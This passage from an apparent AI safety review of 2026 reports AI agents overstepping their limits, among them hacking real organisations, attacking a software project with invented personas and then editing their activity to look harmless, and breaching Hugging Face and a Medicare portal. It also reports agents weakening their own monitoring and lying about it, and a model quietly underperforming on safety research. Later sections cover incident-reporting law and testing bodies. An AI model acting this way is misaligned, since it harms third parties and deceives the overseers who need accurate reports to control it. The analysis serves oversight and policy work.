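
### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Britain's AISI had a similar problem that same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

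In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The agents' actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

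AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most testing. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them.

The tests that went wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had no live monitoring for agents that exceeded their instructions, and the missing monitoring is the easiest failure to correct.

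### OpenAI's other published cases

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government learned of the breach only in September. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July the company paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

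Some problems continued after OpenAI tightened its controls in August. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training for 11 days, until 1 October, after experimental models got around an internet block. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

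Like other published cases, these can't show how common the behaviour is. The British institute's figure of ten runs in 122 is more informative, though it comes from a single challenge with unusually loose controls.

### Covert underperformance in safety research

An agent can also go against its developer's intentions by doing too little. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To test this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

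The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would worry many people too, and OpenAI says openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. Astra instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

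Developers hope that AI will help safety research keep up with AI progress. In a matched comparison, Astra completed almost 40% fewer items when the work was for safety, so using it for both safety and capabilities research could make safety fall further behind. A failed safety experiment would also be hard to interpret, since the idea might be bad or the model might not have tried. Developers could repeat the comparison for every new model and have people redo a sample of its safety work.

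The result shows that a developer can't assume equal effort. It covers only one model on one set of tasks, so it doesn't show that Astra works badly on all safety research.

### Dangerous aims or too much persistence?

The incidents may be early signs of dangerous aims, with models beginning to seek access or freedom from oversight as ends in themselves. Another possible explanation is over-persistence, where a model pursues its assigned task past limits a person would respect.

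Much of the evidence fits over-persistence. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the breach. Many agents already had the answer but kept attacking because they thought the grader would also check how they had found it. Anthropic saw no sign in its first three incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

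Other evidence is harder to explain this way. Some OpenAI agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and passwords for the group. Some of the British institute's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic took a harsher view of that incident and called Mythos 5's behaviour severe.

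A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated does not fully explain the behaviour either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the attack on the software project in a safe simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

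When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. A clear prohibition stopped most attacks, as expected if over-persistence caused them, but three failures in 25 is far too many for a model that can break into real systems. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

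Recklessness and attempts to hide misconduct can both help a model finish its task, so neither is enough to show which of the two readings is correct. The table lists evidence that would better distinguish the two readings.

| What to examine | If the model is over-persistent | If it has dangerous aims | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the model can solve or safely abandon | It rarely oversteps | It still oversteps | Mixed |
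| Access that does not help with the task | It leaves the access alone | It gathers and keeps the access | Some OpenAI agents gathered access for the group |
| Behaviour across unrelated tasks | What it seeks depends on the task | It keeps seeking the same things | Little, because the best-documented breaches all came from hacking tests |
| Monitoring that does not obstruct the task | It leaves the monitoring alone | It weakens or avoids the monitoring | Two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring, and OpenAI has no satisfying explanation |

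Over-persistence currently explains more of the evidence than ambition does. Neither explains Astra's underperformance well, because the model did too little of its assigned work, apparently for ethical reasons. A developer that looks only for ambition or excessive effort would miss this behavior.

Better test results after retraining don't prove that a model has learned a general rule against exceeding its authorisation. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Yet the British institute found in September that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differ, so both results may be right. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of overstepping without learning the general rule.

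Models also behave better when they suspect that someone is testing their alignment. Their written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence too, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what they write when they do.

Researchers could learn more by following a model through training and checking which rewards make it overstep. OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face breach, complex cheating earned rewards and became more common. Järviniemi and colleagues could not run the same check on Mythos 5 because they would have needed detailed information about how Anthropic trained it. Evaluators who now work inside some developers may be able to get that information.

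## Sharing findings and reporting incidents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several groups needed to know about it for different reasons. Hugging Face had to get the agents out and learn what they had taken. Other developers running similar tests needed to know how the agents had reached the internet. Governments needed to know that an unreleased model could do this. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that these needs call for separate mechanisms. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

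| Mechanism | Timing | Direction | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Many directions, among companies, researchers and governments | Learning and prevention | A developer warns its rivals about a trick that gets past its model's safeguards |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, by a deadline | Usually one way, from a company to an authority | Oversight | A developer tells a regulator that its model has injured someone |
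| Incident response | In real time, once someone identifies the incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair | Staff stop an agent, cancel stolen passwords and help the victim |

The three mechanisms need different rules. Sharing depends on trust, because a company will withhold information that a regulator or rival could use against it. Reporting is usually a legal duty, so the law has to define precisely which events trigger it. An authority also needs staff who can act on a report to contain the harm.

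### Where a precursor event belongs

A precursor event is a near miss or warning sign that falls short of a reportable incident. The Forum would generally let companies share these events voluntarily. It argues that a broad legal duty to report them would make serious reports hard to find among minor ones, and that companies would stop mentioning early warnings if doing so created a legal obligation.

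The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May was a precursor event. Under the Forum's scheme, OpenAI could have described it to other developers without having to tell a government. But news of the board did not reach the OpenAI leaders who needed it, so even with an outside channel, OpenAI probably would not have warned other developers.

Which events count as precursors also depends on the legal threshold. California officials decided that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet theirs, so an attack on dozens of another company's servers is legally a precursor event in that state. The Forum's advice is reasonable for a false alarm or a blocked escape attempt, but much harder to defend for events like this one. A wider duty would burden the Forum's own members.

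### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. It covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** ways to defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its behaviour, such as jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules) and poisoned training data.
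- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them and which technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with CBRN weapons, in cyberattacks or through autonomous action.

Ordinary misuse does not fit this list well. Anthropic could share the cover story that the extortionist used on Claude Code as a vulnerability, but the campaign against hospitals was not an attack on a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions that the Forum had briefed members on lessons from OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, so some information about misuse reaches them anyway.

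Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all of which must serve safety or security: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning incident response, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, Google could train Gemini to resist a jailbreak that Anthropic had found, but could not use Anthropic's findings to make Gemini a better product. This limit is hard to enforce for capabilities of concern, because a detailed account of how a model learned to work alone for days would help a rival build a model that could do the same. Companies probably share jailbreaks more freely than findings about such capabilities.

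The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful work. The update does not give the number of items shared, the typical delay or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. The May brief adds that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", also without an example. The Forum could publish counts and delays without revealing anything an attacker could use. Until it does, outsiders must rely on the Forum's own claims that the agreement works.

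Sharing was still restricted to the six members when the Forum published the brief. Hugging Face is not one of them, so the agreement did not entitle it to a warning. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share with governments.

The companies also began to cooperate against illicit distillation, the secret copying of a model through its answers. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs of it through the Forum. Cooperation helps because one developer may see only part of a campaign. Zhipu, for example, used both Claude and another American company's model. A banned customer can also move to a competitor.

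### Legal fears about sharing

Distillation is also the clearest case of the antitrust problem. Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another or agree on, especially about prices, customers and business plans. A shared list of suspicious accounts helps security teams, but it could also become a joint decision to refuse certain customers, who in this case are competitors. According to Bloomberg, uncertainty about antitrust rules limited how much information the companies shared. The Forum keeps its categories and permitted uses narrow partly to guard against accusations of such coordination.

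The other main fear is liability. A company's written description of a weakness is evidence that it knew about the problem, and someone harmed later could use that evidence in court. Regulators may also respond to a disclosure. Mission Local (2026) reports that California's attorney general announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI had disclosed its role in it.

Investigating a serious breach is a proper use of public power. But when disclosure is purely voluntary, an investigation leaves a company that reports a breach worse off than one that stays silent, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Requiring every developer to disclose the same minimum information would reduce this disadvantage.

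The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyberattacks under its rules. It was close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If it lapses, routine sharing of this information becomes legally riskier. Congress wrote the act for network security, so it might not protect a warning that a model can help design a pathogen.

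### The planned US sharing centre

The US government has planned a wider channel, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Companies in sectors like water, finance and healthcare already use such centres to warn one another about attacks. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director responsible for setting up the AI version. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first centre for a technology instead of a sector.

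The centre could reach organisations that the Forum does not. A hospital needs to know that criminals are using agents to break in through badly secured remote-access servers, but it has little use for a collection of jailbreaks.

In February 2026, almost a year after the Forum's agreement, the centre was still being planned. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and gave no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to get the design right so that the industry would not set up a parallel group later.

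CISA's role has since become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the new White House group on AI does not include the agency, and cites experts who think the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act require developers to report some incidents. The table also includes the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines where the Act does not.

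| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How soon | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
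| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As under the Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the Act |

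Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on incident reporting.

The deadlines matter less than the definition of a reportable incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena say that the California and Illinois definitions are identical:

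- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

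The first three kinds require actual harm. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so only the fourth could apply, and Arnold and Llerena find each of its requirements debatable in this case. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had deceived anyone. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet, because the damage was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion.

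California reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either.

This definition depends on whether a model was deceptive and how much an episode raises the risk of catastrophe, which a developer often cannot tell until someone has investigated. If officials wait for those conclusions, they will not receive the information they need to start an investigation. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber ability, and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for most events and, for urgent ones, a simple notice followed by the details.

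OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise concludes that California needs to ensure developers report enough about serious incidents.

### Have any reports become public?

California accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through an online portal. A report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state's first anonymised summary for the governor and legislature is due on 1 January 2027 at the earliest.

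Outsiders therefore can't tell whether California has received any reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

New York has received no reports under its law yet because the duty to report has not begun. The state has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets the first annual summary for 2028. In Europe, neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to publish individual incident reports.

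Summaries written a year later may help legislators revise the law, but they come too late and are too general to warn a company about an attack. Authorities can share individual reports with one another sooner. California may send them to the federal government, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange them securely over an existing platform for financial regulators.

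### The Medicare breach: who had to tell Australia?

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

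OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

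| Delay | Dates | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring of the agent |
| From the record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | A duty to notify the victim |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A direct contact for serious incidents |

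None of the rules in the table of legal duties clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. SB 53 was in force, but the breach caused no death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. Nothing made public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that would meet the fourth definition. The RAISE Act, which has the same definition, had not taken effect.

The Code of Practice comes closest, with its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from 12 August, that deadline would have fallen on 17 August. But the agent was internal, and it is debatable whether the EU's rules cover unreleased models. Even if they do, OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office in Brussels, with no guarantee that the Australian government would be told. Australia's data-breach law would not have helped, because it puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds people's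 personal information.

The current rules lack a duty to tell the victim. If OpenAI had been required to do so within 72 hours, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because a reporting deadline can't start until the developer knows what happened. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay more than any reporting law in this case.

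OpenAI could have sent the agency a two-line warning in August. It can argue that it needed time to check a finding from such a large search, and that a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but that would justify holding back only the full analysis for a few weeks. OpenAI made the delay worse by describing a completed break-in as a vulnerability and sending the notice to a public inbox built for routine tips. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and separately told OpenAI's chief executive that the late disclosure was disappointing. It adds that three other government systems may also have been affected.

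### Findings too dangerous to publish

Australia could fix its portal once it knew about the flaw, but some findings are harder to disclose because attackers could use them long before defenders could protect themselves. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

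In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

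The case for secrecy is stronger for a flaw in encryption than for an ordinary software flaw. A browser's maker can send a fix to most users within weeks, and even that delay is risky, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. Replacing a widely used form of encryption can take years, since it may be built into bank cards, medical devices and industrial equipment.

But slow replacement is also a reason to warn defenders early. Suppose defenders need 24 months to replace a weak method once they know about it, and attackers would find the weakness on their own in 9 months.

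| Choice | Attackers can use it from | Defenders finish | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | Month 0 | Month 24 | 24 months |
| Tell nobody | Month 9 | Month 33 | 24 months |
| Warn only the defenders | Month 9 | Month 24 | 15 months |
| Warn only the defenders, but the details leak in month 3 | Month 3 | Month 24 | 21 months |

Complete secrecy delays the dangerous period without shortening it, because defenders start work only when the attacks begin. Secrecy would work better if attackers were unlikely to find the weakness for decades. That is unlikely with AI, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. In this example, warning the defenders is the best choice even if the details leak, though a leak removes most of the benefit.

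It can be hard to decide who counts as a defender. For a biological finding, the group may include only a few parties, such as other AI developers and companies that make DNA to order, and the public could do little with the details. For cryptography, it includes standards bodies, software makers, banks and foreign governments, and a secret shared that widely will probably get out. The first warning can therefore leave out the method, because organisations can start replacing their encryption once they know which systems to replace and how soon. However, naming a system also shows attackers where to look.

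The NSA should not make this decision alone. It protects American government systems, but it also collects foreign communications, and unpublished weaknesses can help with that work. OpenAI and Anthropic also have reasons to prefer silence, including legal exposure and relations with the government. Independent cryptographers with access to the findings could judge how urgent the weaknesses are and agree with the companies on a date for publishing the details. The companies would postpone that date only for a stated reason.

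## What governments and independent evaluators track

Incident-reporting laws rely on developers to describe what went wrong. Governments and independent groups can also examine models directly, though nearly always with the developer's permission. The table shows the status of the main bodies in early December 2026.

| Body | What it tracks | Access to models | What it publishes | What it can compel |
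|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Abilities that matter for national security | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Little since June 2026 | Nothing |
| Security agencies under Executive Order 14409 (US) | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Nothing so far | Nothing, on paper |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Incidents, and risks in three areas | Whatever developers report | It has commissioned a risk report | Nothing new so far |
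| UK AISI | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, effects on society | Voluntary, often before release | Trends and selected results | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | The four risks in the Code of Practice | Can demand it | No duty to publish its findings on a model | Documents, access and changes to a model |
| METR | Autonomy and the conduct of AI agents | Agreed with each developer | Its own reports, sometimes redacted | Nothing |

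### The American testing centre

CAISI is a small unit of the Commerce Department, which recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none.

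In June the public stopped being able to see most of this work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, reproduces the Republican senator's letter opposing the pause. His best example of useful published research is CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which businesses could use when choosing a model.

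The pause had at least one exception. In July, CAISI and the British institute published their assessment of Kimi K3, which is also a Chinese model. A government that publishes assessments only of foreign models doesn't help its citizens judge the models most of them use.

CAISI is also short of money and leaders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Burns's successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is now filling in.

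In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters told ABC News that closer ties could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more funding. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Both could be right, but CAISI publishes almost nothing, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had changed a finding.

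### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the pause on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its full text. The testing process has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with other agencies, develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director determines what makes a model a "covered frontier model".
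3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore count back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to trusted partners on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March, and the public would get it after the partners.

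The order also has the Treasury lead a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. This could make test results useful to defenders, who are not protected until the flaws are fixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

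The same analysis lists three ways a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. A month is probably long enough for many hacking tests, since even Astra's longest trial on real software took little more than a day. Narrow criteria are a bigger worry because the order's tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

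How voluntary the process is remains in dispute. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A developer that has seen the government make a rival suspend access to a model has a strong reason to agree to testing, even if testing is formally voluntary.

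The US administration finalized its tests of AI models' hacking abilities by early August. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the administration was inviting developers to take part, not compelling them. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official who announced the tests did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results.

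The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, with which it had reached an agreement in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Outsiders therefore can't check even the basic terms, such as which models the framework covers.

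### The Super Intelligence Force

In September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a safety accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep to it.

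The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October, now has part of that job. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It is commissioning a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of AI models. A White House account of the first meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

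The force has taken a firmer line on incidents. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

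Such a system could fill a gap, because it would clearly cover breaches like the one at Hugging Face, which California's law missed. But the force has not said publicly when a report counts as late. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after documenting it, and a company in that position today would not know whether five days or 30 was acceptable. The threat of punishment may also discourage companies from reporting minor warning signs. Publishing a deadline and not penalizing prompt reports that turn out to be false alarms would address both problems.

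### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has a broader remit than the American bodies and publishes more. It has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. The UK government says the institute works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its defence science agencies. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says its results at first went mainly to government and the companies concerned.

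That changed in December 2025 with the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined two years of test results. Among its findings:

- **Cyber.** Models completed half of apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.
- **Self-replication.** Success on simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.
- **Safeguards.** Experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of malicious request. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested.
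- **Biology.** Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The last figure is a ratio of odds, which is easy to misread as a ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had written a workable protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group had, which is less than three times the share. The figure also measures planning, not laboratory work.

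The institute leaves out the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It also says the report isn't meant to compare models or developers, so readers learn that safeguards vary widely but not which developers have weak ones. This may help the institute keep the developers' cooperation but put their customers at some disadvantage. The institute has since published results for several named models, including Kimi K3 and Astra.

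The report found no evidence yet of models sandbagging on their own initiative, but within a year OpenAI reported that Astra had quietly done worse work on safety research. The AI Security Institute has since added new subjects. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses the institute's pre-release testing to track "monitorability", the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system that misbehaves. An annual report is useful for showing trends, but developers and governments need results like these as soon as they are ready.

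The institute's main weakness is that it cannot require developers to provide their models. In September the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after first warning about it, so a similar interruption could have taken up most of the time available for testing.

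Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute rely less on early access. It could, for example, develop ways to verify what an AI agent has done and help British testing companies grow. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants legal powers instead. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the committee, lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including no statutory right to test models, no mandatory incident reports, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

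A British law would have limits, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have little power over a model that a company kept inside its California offices. Compulsion might also reduce goodwill, and developers may voluntarily hand over more than a law would require. AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. A reasonable compromise would be a legal right of access, used only when a voluntary request fails.

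### Europe, the international report and China

The EU AI Office can request documents under the AI Act and test a model through its ordinary interface or its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that follow the Code of Practice send the office a report on each covered model before releasing it in Europe.

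The office can therefore require information that the American and British institutes can only request. But its powers are clearest for models on the European market, and the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents in internal tests and training.

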